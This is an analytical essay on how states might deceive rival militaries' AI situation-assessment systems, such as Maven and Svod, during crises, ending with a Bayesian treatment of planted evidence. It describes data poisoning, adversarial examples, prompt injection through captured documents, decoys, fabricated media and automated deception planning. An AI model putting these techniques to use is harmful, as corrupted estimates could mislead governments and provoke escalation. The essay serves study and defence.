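# Deceiving a rival state's AI situation-assessment systems in a crisis

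## What AI situation-assessment systems do and how a rival can deceive them

A situation-assessment system is software that combines many sources into an estimate of what is happening and what a rival intends. Its sources can include satellite images, radar returns, intercepted messages, drone video, news reports and social-media posts. Intelligence staffs used to do all of this work by hand, but over the past decade they have passed growing parts of it to machine-learning models. These include image classifiers that pick out vehicles and aircraft and, more recently, language models that search documents and write summaries. Any such model can be called an "AI analyst" because it does work a human intelligence analyst would otherwise do.

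These systems are attractive mostly because they can process far more data than human analysts can. In 2022 an officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington.

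A rival who knows that software reads incoming information first can try to corrupt that information. This matters most in a crisis, when two states each fear that the other may be about to attack. A corrupted estimate can then cause a false alarm, in which a state wrongly concludes that an attack is coming, or a false calm, in which it wrongly concludes that none is.

### From sensor to briefing

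Suppose that during such a crisis, a satellite image shows that the bombers usually parked at a rival's base are gone. If they have dispersed to smaller airfields, that is an indicator, an observable event that is more likely if the rival is preparing to act. The indicator is not conclusive, because a government that fears an attack also disperses its bombers to protect them.

At the collection stage, the rival controls what the satellite can photograph. It can fly the bombers out, hide them in shelters, or put dummies on another runway. Satellite orbits are predictable, so the rival can also choose what is in the open when one passes over.

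The next step is classification, in which a computer-vision model outlines each object and labels it, for example as a "bomber" or "fuel truck". According to CSIS, the American platform Maven displays the label as a yellow box on the user's screen. A rival can try an adversarial example, which is an input altered, often slightly, so that the model misclassifies it. Classifiers also make mistakes without interference. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* that a model trained to find flooded buildings in pictures of Houston would not necessarily work on Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks different. A rival can look for gaps in training like this one.

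Fusion combines reports from several sensors or sources into one estimate, so the system weighs the empty apron alongside other evidence, such as radio traffic from the base, radar tracks, and posts by people who live near other airfields. The US command for the Middle East fed its version of Maven from 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS. Using many sources should make deception harder, because forging several that agree is harder than forging one, but only if the sources are independent. If the rival has also staged the radio traffic and written the posts, fusion may treat one deception as three independent pieces of evidence. Probasco and colleagues describe a milder version of this problem that can occur without an enemy, in which a single busy sensor floods the data stream and both people and computers give it too much weight.

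The system then retrieves background material, such as where this bomber regiment normally flies and whether it dispersed during last year's exercise. Language-model tools often fetch documents and give them to the model along with the question, so someone who can alter the reference library can change how the model interprets an accurate photograph. For example, if they delete the record of last year's exercise, a routine dispersal looks unprecedented.

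A language model can now write the summary, the step where the output moves from describing what is on the ground to interpreting it. According to CSIS, Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the US agency that handles satellite imagery, has said that language models help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and find patterns over time in thousands of detections. A rival can interfere at this step through prompt injection, in which a captured or intercepted document contains wording that the model treats as an instruction. The model can also drop caveats when it compresses forty pages into a paragraph, even without a rival's interference.

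In the last stage, an officer takes the paragraph and the map to a leader and briefs them. The main weakness here is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, go further and argue that the software has already structured the decision before any human is involved. The rival can also try to influence the leader directly, with speeches, leaks and private messages that make the false estimate seem plausible.

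Real systems are less orderly than this sequence, since analysts send queries back to earlier stages and one tool's outputs feed another. In *Fighting with Data*, a monograph on trust in military AI, Pfaff (2026) describes thinking as spread across a network of people, data, models, interfaces and institutions. A false item may therefore enter at one point in the network while the person best placed to recognise it works at another.

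### The systems in use in 2026

The Maven Smart System, which the US company Palantir builds for the Pentagon, is the best documented of these systems. It grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 effort to sort through drone footage. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that it now combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other inputs into a single picture of the battlefield. The US military uses it in every regional command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

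The US air and missile campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS estimates is ten times what was possible before the platform existed. After 38 days the count had passed 13,000, or about 340 a day. Pentagon officials told a conference in September that Maven had about 50,000 users in January and has had more than 100,000 since the war began (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Officers are supposed to review every target, but critics whom Klare cites worry that at this pace the review becomes a formality.

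When the war began, the language model inside Maven was Anthropic's Claude, which summarised information and could not fire weapons, according to Scientific American. The Pentagon and Anthropic had fallen out before the first strikes over contract limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that Maven had moved to other models months earlier and that its users now had OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. A month later Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, still thought it unclear whether the military had found an adequate replacement. The change probably both hinders and helps a rival trying to deceive Maven. What the rival has learned about one model's weak points may not apply to the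 next, but operators may also be less able to tell when the new model is wrong.

Russia's nearest equivalent is Svod, a set of linked digital services that give troops information on the air, electronic and engineering situation. Deputy defence minister Dmitry Shcherbinin told the newspaper Kommersant that all six Russian force groupings were using it to some extent by September 2026, in Sotak's interview *«ИИ уже стал фактором военного превосходства»* (2026). He insisted that Svod provides situational awareness and does not automate command. It is harder to establish how much AI Svod contains. The ministry is introducing AI to analyse the situation and has put some tools into combat trials, according to Kommersant's *В Минобороны рассказали о боевой апробации ИИ-систем* (2026). It also runs a language-model reference system with more than 2,000 users and a platform for AI agents with more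 than 1,400, but the uses listed in Khomyakov's *Russia’s Defense Ministry Expands AI and SVOD Adoption* (2026) are office work, such as drafting regulations and making presentations. In June the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, described Russian tests of a new battle-management system, according to Channel 24's *В России тестируют новую единую систему управления боем для своих войск* (2026). That system may be Svod under another description or something separate.

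The public evidence on China is thinner. Probasco and colleagues found that the People's Liberation Army had asked suppliers for decision-making models at battalion and company level, and that a Chinese firm, StarSee, was offering a "Real-time Combat Intelligence Guidance System". A request for proposals and a sales description show what the army wants but not what it has fielded. In *The Data Is the Target*, Sam Bresnick and Probasco (2026) nevertheless count China, Russia and Israel among the states adopting sophisticated decision-support systems, and add that Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target US bases.

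Israel's Lavender and Gospel nominate targets in Gaza. They are known mainly through journalists' interviews with people who worked with the systems. According to an account that Probasco and colleagues cite, officers supervised the output closely before October 2023 but afterwards stopped reviewing each nomination.

Nearly everything public therefore concerns finding targets in a war already under way, not judging whether a rival is about to start one. Probasco and colleagues list "early warning of preparations for war" among the uses that governments and companies have proposed, and they are wary of it. A weather model learns from enormous numbers of past cases, but the political upheavals that early-warning tools are meant to predict number in the hundreds at most. It is not publicly known whether any leader now receives strategic warning that AI helped to write. Little is known, either,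 about how well these systems resist deception. The CSIS account of Maven, which rests partly on unpublished Palantir documents, contains no error rates and no results from tests against decoys or forgeries. The Pentagon may also be growing less open. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported in November that after President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rename its AI office, experts urged it to keep sharing the kind of information the office used to supply.

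### What counts as deception

Ryan and Singer (2025), in *The Future of Deception in War*, define deception as deliberately misleading an enemy so that it acts in ways that serve the deceiver's goals. Under the US doctrine they summarise, a plan that only makes the enemy believe something is incomplete, because it must lead to a particular decision. The target is the enemy's decision maker, and the enemy's sensors and intelligence apparatus are the channel that carries the deceiver's story.

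An AI analyst doesn't fit neatly into that scheme, because it is part of the channel but also makes some of the judgments that the doctrine assigns to people. A deceiver may now need a story that first produces the intended output from a classifier and then convinces a general, and the same evidence may not do both.

Intent separates deception from honest error. On the first day of the Iran war, a US cruise missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. According to the preliminary US assessment that Klare describes, American intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had long since become a school. Officials blamed human error, and it is unclear whether AI contributed. No Iranian deception was involved, but the fault lay in background material that nobody had updated, and a rival able to plant an equivalent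 fault on purpose could expect a similar result. It might be impossible to distinguish the planted fault from an honest one using only the information in the system.

Hallucination is a failure of the model itself. Language models sometimes produce confident but false statements, so a summary can report a nonexistent missile brigade even when no rival has tried to deceive the system. The models can also produce a made-up rationale for a recommendation, and it tends to match what the user expects, as Probasco and colleagues note. In a crisis, an analyst who finds a false statement in a summary has to work out whether it came from hallucination or deception, because a hallucination calls for a better model, while a deception is evidence about what the rival is doing.

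Cyberattacks that only disable a system also differ from deception. Jamming a radar or wiping a server cuts off the victim's information, and the victim usually knows it, whereas a deceived system keeps producing estimates that look normal. A state can combine the two by disabling the sensors that would contradict the deception and leaving the others alone.

Deception comes in two types. The first, misleading deception, makes the target confident of something false. The US Army's 2019 deception manual, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quotes, describes the victim as "especially certain and very wrong". The manual recommends this type against strong-minded commanders who accept risk, and advises building on what they already believe.

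The Allied deception before the Normandy landings of June 1944 is the standard example. The Allies wanted Germany to expect the main invasion at the Pas-de-Calais, the French coast nearest England, where German commanders already thought it most likely. They invented an army group in south-east England and named George Patton, an American general whom the Germans respected, as its commander. Operators transmitted the radio traffic such a force would have produced, and crews moored dummy landing craft where German aircraft could photograph them. German agents whom British intelligence had turned sent matching reports. Three days after the landings, one of these agents, Juan Pujol García, told Berlin that Normandy was a diversion, and the German high command kept strong forces near Calais for weeks. German intelligence compared its sources with one another, but they agreed because the Allies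 controlled most of them.

Ambiguity-increasing deception leaves the target unsure what to believe. The manual lists delay, paralysis and badly scattered forces among its intended effects, and describes indecisive, cautious commanders as the best victims. When soldiers without insignia seized the Crimean parliament in February 2014, Vladimir Putin denied that they were Russian and called them local self-defence units. Many people guessed the truth, but for some weeks other governments had to argue over what was happening while Russia took control of the peninsula. In April, Putin acknowledged that Russian troops had taken part. How much the doubt delayed a response is debatable, since Ukraine's new government was in no state to fight anyway. But the example does show that this type of deception only requires a story that is hard to rule out until the operation is finished.

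### Three routes into the system

A planted signal is a real physical or electronic emission arranged so that the rival's sensors record something misleading. The sensors work correctly and the recording is authentic, but the inference drawn from it is false. Ryan and Singer recount that before an attack near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024, Ukrainian drones dropped loudspeakers behind Russian lines to play recorded Ukrainian voices, so that soldiers seemed to be where there were none. Dummy aircraft and staged radio traffic work the same way. The deception enters when the data is collected, so checking the file for tampering cannot expose it.

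Fabricated media are images, recordings, documents or reports invented or altered to pass as genuine. A rival can produce them without staging anything for a sensor to record, and can deliver them through open sources, human agents, or files it expects the other side to steal. Maven takes in social-media feeds alongside classified inputs, according to an Economist investigation summarised by the Ukrainian site Hvylya, so a forged video might reach it without the help of a spy or hacker.

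Data poisoning corrupts the data an AI system learns from or the reference sources it consults. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a study for the Israeli institute INSS, stresses that the user may never see the manipulated item, only its effects on a search result or a model's output much later. A deepfake, by contrast, has to be seen by someone. One poisoning technique is to switch the labels on training examples so that the model learns false associations. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* gives the example of a surveillance classifier that learns from contaminated terrain data and then misreads the terrain.

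These routes can overlap. Svod stores everything it receives from outside sources, and Shcherbinin has said that this store can be used to train military neural networks, TASS reports. If it is used that way, a decoy that fools a Russian sensor today could, if nobody detects it, become a training example for a model that interprets later images.

### What escalation means

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as crossing an important line. A conflict may escalate from threats to shooting, from military targets to cities, or from conventional weapons to nuclear ones. Rosen and Anderson-Samways say that corrupted inputs to military AI could cause unintended escalation, but the technical failures they list come from experiments with advanced models, not from recorded crises.

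A false alarm may push a government to strike first or to put its forces on alert, and the other side may then treat that alert as an indicator in its own assessment. A false calm may leave a government unprepared, or lead it to press harder than it would if it saw its rival's preparations. How long a leader can wait for better evidence depends heavily on the second-strike force, the nuclear weapons meant to survive an attack and retaliate. A government that trusts its submarines to survive can wait when a warning is doubtful, but one that expects to lose its missiles in the first half hour of an attack may feel that it has to act on the estimate it has.

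## Three views on whether AI analysts favour the deceiver

Writers on military AI disagree about whether a state becomes easier to deceive when software analyses its intelligence first. Some think the software is easier to fool than the human staff it replaces. Others think it is harder to fool because it draws on far more sensors and has a far better memory. A smaller group, mostly connected with the American research organisation RAND, thinks AI helps the side that is hiding something, whether the opposing analyst is a machine or a person.

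Most of this writing is about battlefields, where an army wants to know where the enemy's guns are. In a crisis, a government also has to judge what its rival intends, and an argument about locating guns may not apply to judging intentions.

### AI as the easier target

The most detailed case for this view comes from people who plan to do the deceiving. In Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive*, Singer and Graham (2025) describe what Chinese officers call "counter-AI warfare", a body of writing and training on how to make an enemy's military AI fail. A May 2025 article in PLA Daily, the newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), set out the idea and recommended attacking data, algorithms and computing power all at once.

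Attacks on data change what the enemy's system takes in. Troops can coat a vehicle or fit it with emitters to give it the radar, heat and visual profile of a different vehicle, and can even imitate another engine's vibration. They can also feed junk or slip corrupted examples into the enemy's data. Attacks on algorithms use inputs designed to exploit a model's known weaknesses, for instance by sending it on long, fruitless searches. Attacks on computing power range from missile and cyber strikes on data centres to flooding the area with electromagnetic noise so that the enemy's computers waste capacity processing it.

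In a crisis that has not yet become a war, a repainted truck or a false radio signal is easier to use than a bomb on a data centre, because it does not commit either side to fighting and the bombing would start the war. Subtler attacks on computing power can help a deceiver by leaving the system too little capacity to check one source against another.

Morris, Gao and Wei (2025), in *PLA Watch #5*, separately noted the newspaper's call for "anti-AI warfare" that month and explained that its writers expect the United States to rely heavily on AI in future conflicts. The newspaper's editors review what they print for alignment with military and party positions, according to the translator's notes to *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, an article from the same newspaper. This suggests that the idea is at least officially tolerated, but a newspaper column doesn't show that it is military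 doctrine.

Singer and Graham's main example is an exercise at Zhurihe, a PLA training ground in the Gobi Desert. One night the Blue Force fired on what its sensors and AI-assisted targeting had identified as the Red Force's artillery, and appeared to destroy battery after battery. Blue then began to move its guns before Red could fire back. The controllers stopped the exercise and revealed that Red had already destroyed more than half of Blue's firing units. The Red commander had scattered decoy guns across the range, along with what he called "professional stand-ins", which imitated the signatures of units and troops. Blue had revealed the positions of its guns to Red by firing at these decoys.

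Red therefore gained twice from one deception, and something similar could happen in a crisis. A government that believed a planted signal and dispersed its missile launchers would show its rival where the launchers go. But the exercise is weak evidence about AI. The account gives no date and does not separate the software's mistakes from those of the sensors or Blue's officers. Human gunners were also firing at dummy guns long before computers existed.

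People who think AI is easier to fool than human analysts argue partly that models lack context. Mark Askew and Antonio Salinas, two US Army officers writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, argue that AI tools are excellent at recognising patterns but struggle to understand how something outside their training data changes the meaning of a situation. They suggest swamping such tools with false signals or showing them something new. A commander can also mislead the enemy with accurate information, as Hannibal did at Cannae in 216 BCE. He put his weaker troops in the centre of his line, in plain view, and the Romans attacked there and were encircled. A classifier that labelled every Carthaginian soldier correctly would not have saved them. But Hannibal fooled humans, so Cannae supports the point that an observer can see accurately and still misunderstand a situation, but doesn't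 show that machines understand less than people do.

Models also tend to fail in repeatable ways, which lets a deceiver rehearse. Someone with a copy of the model, or a similar one, can test many versions of a decoy or forged order and keep the one that works, which they couldn't do with a rival's general staff. Chinese analysts recommend testing how enemy algorithms make decisions, according to Defense One, and Chinese companies already sell software that could help. RealSafe, from the company RealAI, automatically builds test cases that try to fool a model. RealAI markets it for defence, but an attacker could use it too. The deceiver still needs access to the right model, because a trick that works on one may fail on another. Anyone can open an account to use the commercial language models that Maven's users have, but a classifier trained on secret imagery is much harder to obtain.

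If a shared model misreads a photograph, every headquarters that uses the model gets the same wrong answer, and their agreement can look like confirmation. When a single analyst makes the mistake, a colleague at another headquarters may read the photograph correctly and object.

Krohley (2025), in *Anchoring Intelligence*, is more concerned with what the US military feeds its models than with the models themselves. Military planners now depend on social media and online news to understand civilian populations and track a rival's messaging. Krohley argues that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, will fill those channels with false material. A single agent system can run thousands of invented accounts, each with its own history and posting habits, and can produce satellite images of deployments that never happened. Humans cannot sort through this quickly enough,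 so Krohley wants the military to filter it with its own agents, but he doubts that filtering will be enough. Without a steady supply of first-hand reports from people on the spot, he expects the software to create a "compelling illusion of understanding", because commanders will see so much data, so well presented, that they will think they understand the situation.

Krohley runs a consultancy that specialises in this kind of fieldwork, so he has a commercial interest in the remedy he proposes. His argument also has a slightly different target from the Chinese one, because a human analyst who reads the same polluted internet has the same problem. If Krohley is right, AI adds speed and misplaced confidence.

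Chinese writers think their own systems are vulnerable too. PLA Daily (2020) warned that algorithms built on big data were still fragile when given poisoned data, and that breaking into an enemy's systems is normal in war. In *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 articles published in PLA-affiliated journals and newspapers between January 2024 and July 2025. They found worries about hidden backdoors and about "information cocoons", in which a commander sees only what the system has selected. The likely attackers' fear of the same attacks gives this view some support, although officers who write about threats have reasons to make them sound serious.

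### AI as the harder target

The opposing case begins with the growing reach of sensors. Christian Brose, the head of strategy at the American arms company Anduril, argued in a 2019 essay that the world was becoming "one giant sensor" and that hiding in it would become far more difficult, if not impossible. Once armies had technologies such as quantum sensors, he wrote, "there will be nowhere to hide". Corn's *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War* still quoted the essay in 2026 as the standard statement of the position. Admiral Bill Owens made a similar prediction at the turn of the century. He expected that American commanders would soon see everything of military significance in a combat zone, and they still cannot. Brose's side can reply that Owens had the sensors but lacked the software to read them all.

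Wider coverage makes deception harder because the deceiver has more details to fake. Suppose a government wants its rival to believe that a bomber regiment has moved to a northern airfield. Dummy aircraft and some radio traffic might fool a small human staff. A system that processes all the available data can also check for fuel deliveries, new heat from the barracks, changes in road traffic, and new phones near the runway. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) even lists data from dating apps, which can reveal where troops have gone. If the deceiver has a 90 per cent chance of getting each detail right, and the details are independent, its chance of getting ten right is about 35 per cent, and of getting twenty right about 12 per cent. One mismatch may not expose the whole plan, but it gives the other side something to investigate.

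Some Chinese officers have the same hope. A writer in PLA Daily (2021) described a battlefield full of intelligent sensors and a network that would link their reports and check them against one another. The writer thought decisions based only on a commander's experience already looked slow and clumsy by comparison.

AI systems also have advantages in memory and stamina. In a joint study by the Special Competitive Studies Project in Washington and Britain's Alan Turing Institute, Balakrishnan and colleagues write that human analysts miss things because they run short of time, misjudge a source's credibility, or leave out relevant data they didn't know existed. A system that monitors Chinese or Russian troop activity around the clock could report changes sooner. It could also search the whole record of past conflicts for patterns that analysts had overlooked, without people having to decide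 beforehand which indicators mattered. Such a system gives less help to a deceiver who relies on night-shift analysts being tired or on the target forgetting what last year's exercise looked like.

The most interesting argument on this side is that models lack some of the motives that bias human analysts. Analysts can become attached to their theories, which a deceiver can exploit. An analyst who was embarrassed by a false warning last month may also worry about their career, whereas a model has no career to protect. Balakrishnan and colleagues say that generative AI is less susceptible to human cognitive biases and could help analysts come up with scenarios they had not considered. Morris and colleagues found a similar idea in the same PLA Daily series that called for anti-AI warfare. The series recommends "data thinking" partly as a way to overcome cognitive bias, and criticises many officers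 for still relying on intuition.

A model that is less susceptible to human biases can still have some. It learns from what people wrote, so it may absorb an intelligence service's favourite theory from the service's old reports. To be harder to deceive than a general, a model needs biases that are harder for a rival to discover and use, which is doubtful if the rival can rehearse against the model.

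In *A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming*, an article for a Taiwanese navy journal, Zhang (張) warns that Chinese decision systems can now infer the missing parts of an incomplete picture, which could undo the concealment Taiwan has relied on to keep its forces alive. The warning carries weight because he has no interest in praising Chinese technology. He proposes polluting the systems' data and setting out decoys, so he evidently thinks that a system can be good at finding hidden ships and still be open to deception. The Australian Department of Defence's 2021 paper *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles* makes the same combination its central idea, which it calls "find and fool". According to the paper, AI is better and much faster than people at finding things in a cluttered background, but lacks robustness against an opponent who sets out to fool it.

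Finding hidden forces is also only part of strategic warning. Balakrishnan and colleagues sort existing prediction tools by how far ahead they look. Tools that score a country's instability may look years ahead, and those that forecast the result of an expected event, such as an election, look months ahead. Tools that predict where something will happen usually look a week or less ahead, and users have applied them to Ukraine and the Taiwan Strait. These are the closest to what a government would want in a crisis, and they draw on satellite images, social media and news, all of which a rival can influence to some extent.

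The authors acknowledge other limits. In April 2025 they found no AI system that could reliably predict when a conflict would break out. Most conflict datasets held a few dozen data points, while the authors would like tens of thousands of events. Leaders sometimes act on impulse, and people who intend to deceive are hard to capture in training data. The authors also call detecting hidden, poisoned or corrupted data a critical technical challenge. They cite two successes: Rhombus Power's reportedly accurate predictions of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and the US military's Raven Sentry, which predicted Taliban attacks in Afghanistan. Both are evidence in favour of AI as a source of warning, but neither tested how the software would have coped with an enemy who knew about it and was trying to mislead it.

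### AI as a gift to the deceiver, whoever does the analysis

*Military Deception* (Geist and Blumenthal, 2019) starts from an advantage that the deceiver has however good the analyst is. The deceiver knows the truth about its own forces and knows that the other side is looking for signs of it. The analyst has to work backwards from noisy and incomplete data, some of it planted.

An advantage that large should already have made deception dominant in warfare. Geist and Blumenthal think it did not because armies planned deception haphazardly, often through gifted amateurs, and because commanders were reluctant to commit troops and equipment to a trick that might fail. A deception that the enemy sees through can be worse than none. They argue that AI changes this by turning deception into something a computer can optimise.

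They call the result a "fog of war machine", an automated planner for deception. It starts with a comprehensive model of the deceiver's own forces, built from records of their real operations. It can use this model to predict how those forces look to a radar, a camera or a radio receiver, then choose the mix of decoys, fake signal traffic and carefully arranged real equipment that gives the enemy the worst picture the budget allows.

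Much of this would be ambiguity-increasing deception. Geist and Blumenthal use the example of a computer-generated picture that looks at first glance like the inside of a room but contains no object anyone can name. An army might make a battlefield similarly hard to read, so that expensive sensors collected plenty of data that neither a person nor a machine could interpret. A generative adversarial network produced the picture. In such a network, one model generates fakes, another is trained to detect them, and each improves in response to the other. Image generation methods have changed since 2019, but the argument doesn't depend on that one.

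They argue that detection software does not solve the analyst's problem, because a detector has to learn from genuine examples and the deceiver controls how many its rival sees. The deceiver can also contaminate those examples by adding the marks of a fake to its real radio traffic, so that the detector rejects genuine messages.

The remaining step concerns fusion. To locate many objects with several sensors, software has to work out which reports refer to the same object. If three sensors each report ten objects, there are about 13 trillion ways to match the reports. Adding ten decoys that all three sensors pick up raises the number to roughly 6 followed by 36 zeros. Computer scientists call this kind of problem NP-hard, meaning that every known method for solving all cases exactly takes explosively more computing time as the problem grows. In practice, programs take shortcuts, such as discarding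 matches that would require a truck to travel at the speed of a jet. These often work well, but they rest on assumptions, and Geist and Blumenthal expect fog of war machines to search for cases in which the assumptions fail. They add that no amount of intelligence, even a superintelligent AI's, fixes a wrong assumption.

The mathematics is sound, but NP-hardness describes only how hard the worst cases are, and the deceiver would still have to find such cases and stage them with real trucks and transmitters. The result also applies to tracking objects, not to judging whether a government means to attack. That is a question about intentions, and the number of possible matches doesn't affect how hard it is to answer.

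Geist developed the argument in his 2023 book *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, which traces the ambition to see everything back to SAGE, the American air-defence computer network of the 1950s. The book argues that the techniques that might one day find submarines at sea are also the best tools for hiding them. Geist expects states to seek security by making it harder for their rivals to understand what is happening. One way is to arrange a situation so that it has several reasonable interpretations, none of which the rival can quickly confirm or rule out. He calls this "engineered multistability". For example, a deceiver could deliberately make the disappearance of bombers from a runway fit an attack, an exercise and a precaution equally well.

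RAND returned to the subject in January 2026 with a report summarised in Burdette (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*. Geist is one of the report's seven authors, so it is more a continuation of the same line of thought than an independent confirmation. It examines whether AI will favour large forces or sophisticated ones, the side that hides or the side that searches, tight central control or local initiative, and attackers or defenders in cyberspace. It advises the US military to look for ways to use AI that exploit mass, deception, mission command (in which local units decide how to carry out a senior commander's aims) and cyber resilience.

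ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes a hypothetical software system that directs swarms of cheap autonomous decoys, times real movements for when no satellite is overhead, generates false radio traffic, and occasionally lets the enemy see a genuine unit to add to the confusion. Cheap decoys answer the old complaint that deception ties up forces a commander needs elsewhere. Running the system every day also denies the enemy the long stretches of ordinary behaviour it could learn from if a staff planned only one grand deception a year.

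This argument also counters the point about coverage. A deceiver who struggles to keep twenty details consistent by hand can use software to track them. Corn, a former chief lawyer of US Cyber Command, notes that generative AI can now produce "machine-like" material meant for other machines to read, including false radar, heat and sound signatures. But people still have to put a false heat source in a barracks and false trucks on a road, and a plan that is consistent in the computer may go wrong if a driver takes the wrong turning.

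The argument also tends to overlook what the deceiver does not know. The deceiver knows where its own bombers are, but not which sensors the rival has, how the rival's software weighs them, or what the rival's leader already believes. A fog of war machine can calculate how misleading a plan ought to be, but finding out whether the plan worked requires information from inside the rival's headquarters. Geist and Blumenthal partly concede this when they quote the strategist Paul Bracken, who observed that it is hard to prove a deception will work.

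### Where the views part

Few of these writers hold one view in pure form. Zhang fears Chinese AI and proposes to fool it. PLA Daily has published the case for attacking the enemy's AI alongside the case for adopting more of its own, and after the US campaign against Iran it urged the PLA to speed up, as Liu, in *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military*, reported. Much of the disagreement comes down to matters of fact:

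- How much of what the system reads can a rival reach? Krohley assumes a great deal, because so much of it comes from the open internet. Brose's argument needs some sources that the rival cannot touch, or does not know about. Geist and Blumenthal think the rival has a hand in nearly everything, since it decides what its forces do in front of the sensors.

- How good is the machine's judgement when someone is trying to mislead it? The relevant comparison is with a human staff given the same planted material and the same time, and the record of human staffs is not flattering. The answer may also differ between an image classifier asked to label a truck and a language model asked what a government intends. It certainly changes with time, and PLA Daily's remark about fragile algorithms is from 2020. How far a system should move its estimate on evidence that may be planted is part of the same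 problem.

- Do human checks help? Balakrishnan and colleagues would bring people in later in the process, to validate information and trace where it came from. Krohley would have people supply their own reports from the start. Defense One describes Chinese plans to add deception to simulations so that officers practise spotting bad advice and overriding it. The foreword to Pfaff's monograph expects the advantage to go to systems that expose uncertainty and encourage critical inquiry. All of this assumes that the person checking knows something the machine does not. An officer who sees only the machine's summary has little to check it with.

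- What does any of this do to a crisis? Geist and Blumenthal predict a "more jittery world", in which even a sincere attempt at openness looks as if it might be staged. The PLA Daily article of 2020 worried that AI would shorten the time for decisions and so strengthen the temptation to strike first. Yet Wang and colleagues found little attention to escalation in the more recent Chinese literature. If Geist is right that AI helps to hide submarines, it might also make leaders calmer about losing their second-strike force, even while it makes them less sure what the other side is doing.

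## How far evidence that may be planted should change an estimate

Geist and Blumenthal hold that the deceiver has an advantage whether humans or machines do the analysis. Bayes' rule can test part of that claim because it determines how much any assessor should change an estimate in response to evidence a rival may control.

Bayes' rule starts from a prior, the probability the assessor gives to an attack before the new evidence arrives. The likelihood ratio is how often such evidence appears when the rival is preparing to attack, divided by how often it appears when the rival isn't. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the revised odds, which can be converted to a probability called the posterior. *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, by Zlotnick, a CIA analyst who took part in the agency's trials of the method in the 1960s, gives the example of foreign troops moving to a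 border. If an analyst thinks the move is twice as likely before a war as at other times, the ratio is 2 and the odds of war double.

### One indicator

The figures here are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose the prior probability that a rival is preparing an attack is 2%, and that its bombers leave their usual base in 80% of real preparations and 2% of quiet periods, a likelihood ratio of 40. In 1,000 periods, 20 would be preparations, and the bombers would leave in 16 of them. The other 980 would be quiet, and the bombers would leave in about 20 of those. An assessor who sees that the bombers have left should therefore put the chance of an attack at 16 in 36, or about 45%.

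Suppose the rival also stages a dispersal in 10% of quiet periods. The bombers are then gone in about 116 quiet periods instead of 20, and the posterior falls to about 12%. An assessor who doesn't know about the staging will see the same photograph and still estimate 45%, which is nearly four times too high.

People easily forget the second half of the ratio, which is how likely the evidence would be if the conclusion were false. *Midway Revisited* (Stech and Elsässer, 2004), a study from the American research organisation MITRE, describes a hypothetical agency that detects krypton gas and concludes that a country has a nuclear weapons programme. But engineers also use krypton to find leaks in pipelines, so in a country full of pipelines the gas proves little. A government could even release some as a cheap way to frighten its neighbours.

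Analysts often handle doubtful evidence by rating its reliability. Zlotnick's earlier article, *A Theorem for Prediction*, warns that this can become circular. In 1962, an analyst who thought the Soviet Union would never send strategic missiles to Cuba would rate refugees' sightings of missiles as unreliable, and would then find no good evidence of missiles. Zlotnick proposed that the analyst ask how much more likely such reports are if the missiles are coming than if they aren't, instead of asking whether a given report is true. The same question works for a planted signal, because it already allows for fabricated reports.

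Software that detects fakes can recover some of the lost information. Suppose a detector flags 80% of staged dispersals and wrongly flags 10% of genuine ones. The 12% estimate then rises to about 28% if the detector raises no flag, and falls back to the original 2% if it does. These changes depend on the gap between the two rates. *Deception by Design* (2015), a game-theory paper on network defence, points out that a warning is useless if it is equally common for truth and for lies. Geist and Blumenthal's idea of adding the marks of a fake to genuine radio traffic is meant to close that gap.

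A crisis weakens the indicator even if nobody plants evidence, because governments that fear an attack also disperse their bombers. Zlotnick noticed that troop movements late in a confrontation look almost as likely if a large state only means to bully its neighbour as if it means to invade. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, and a report of such movements should barely change the estimate. If a rival with no plan to attack would disperse its bombers in 40% of crises, the ratio in the example drops from 40 to 2.

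### Several indicators from one deceiver

Suppose that a burst of radio traffic follows the dispersal and is as strong an indicator as the missing bombers. If neither is staged and the two are independent, the assessor can multiply the odds by 40 twice, and the posterior is 97%. If one deceiver stages both together in 10% of quiet periods, the posterior is about 11.5%. The second indicator then lowers the estimate very slightly, because a real preparation shows both signs only 64% of the time, while this deceiver always supplies both.

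An indicator that the rival can't manipulate should change the estimate far more than one it may have planted. If the bombers may be for show but the radio traffic comes from a channel the rival doesn't know anyone can hear, the two together give an estimate of about 85%. The calculation therefore supports Geist and Blumenthal when the deceiver can reach every channel, and Brose when it can't.

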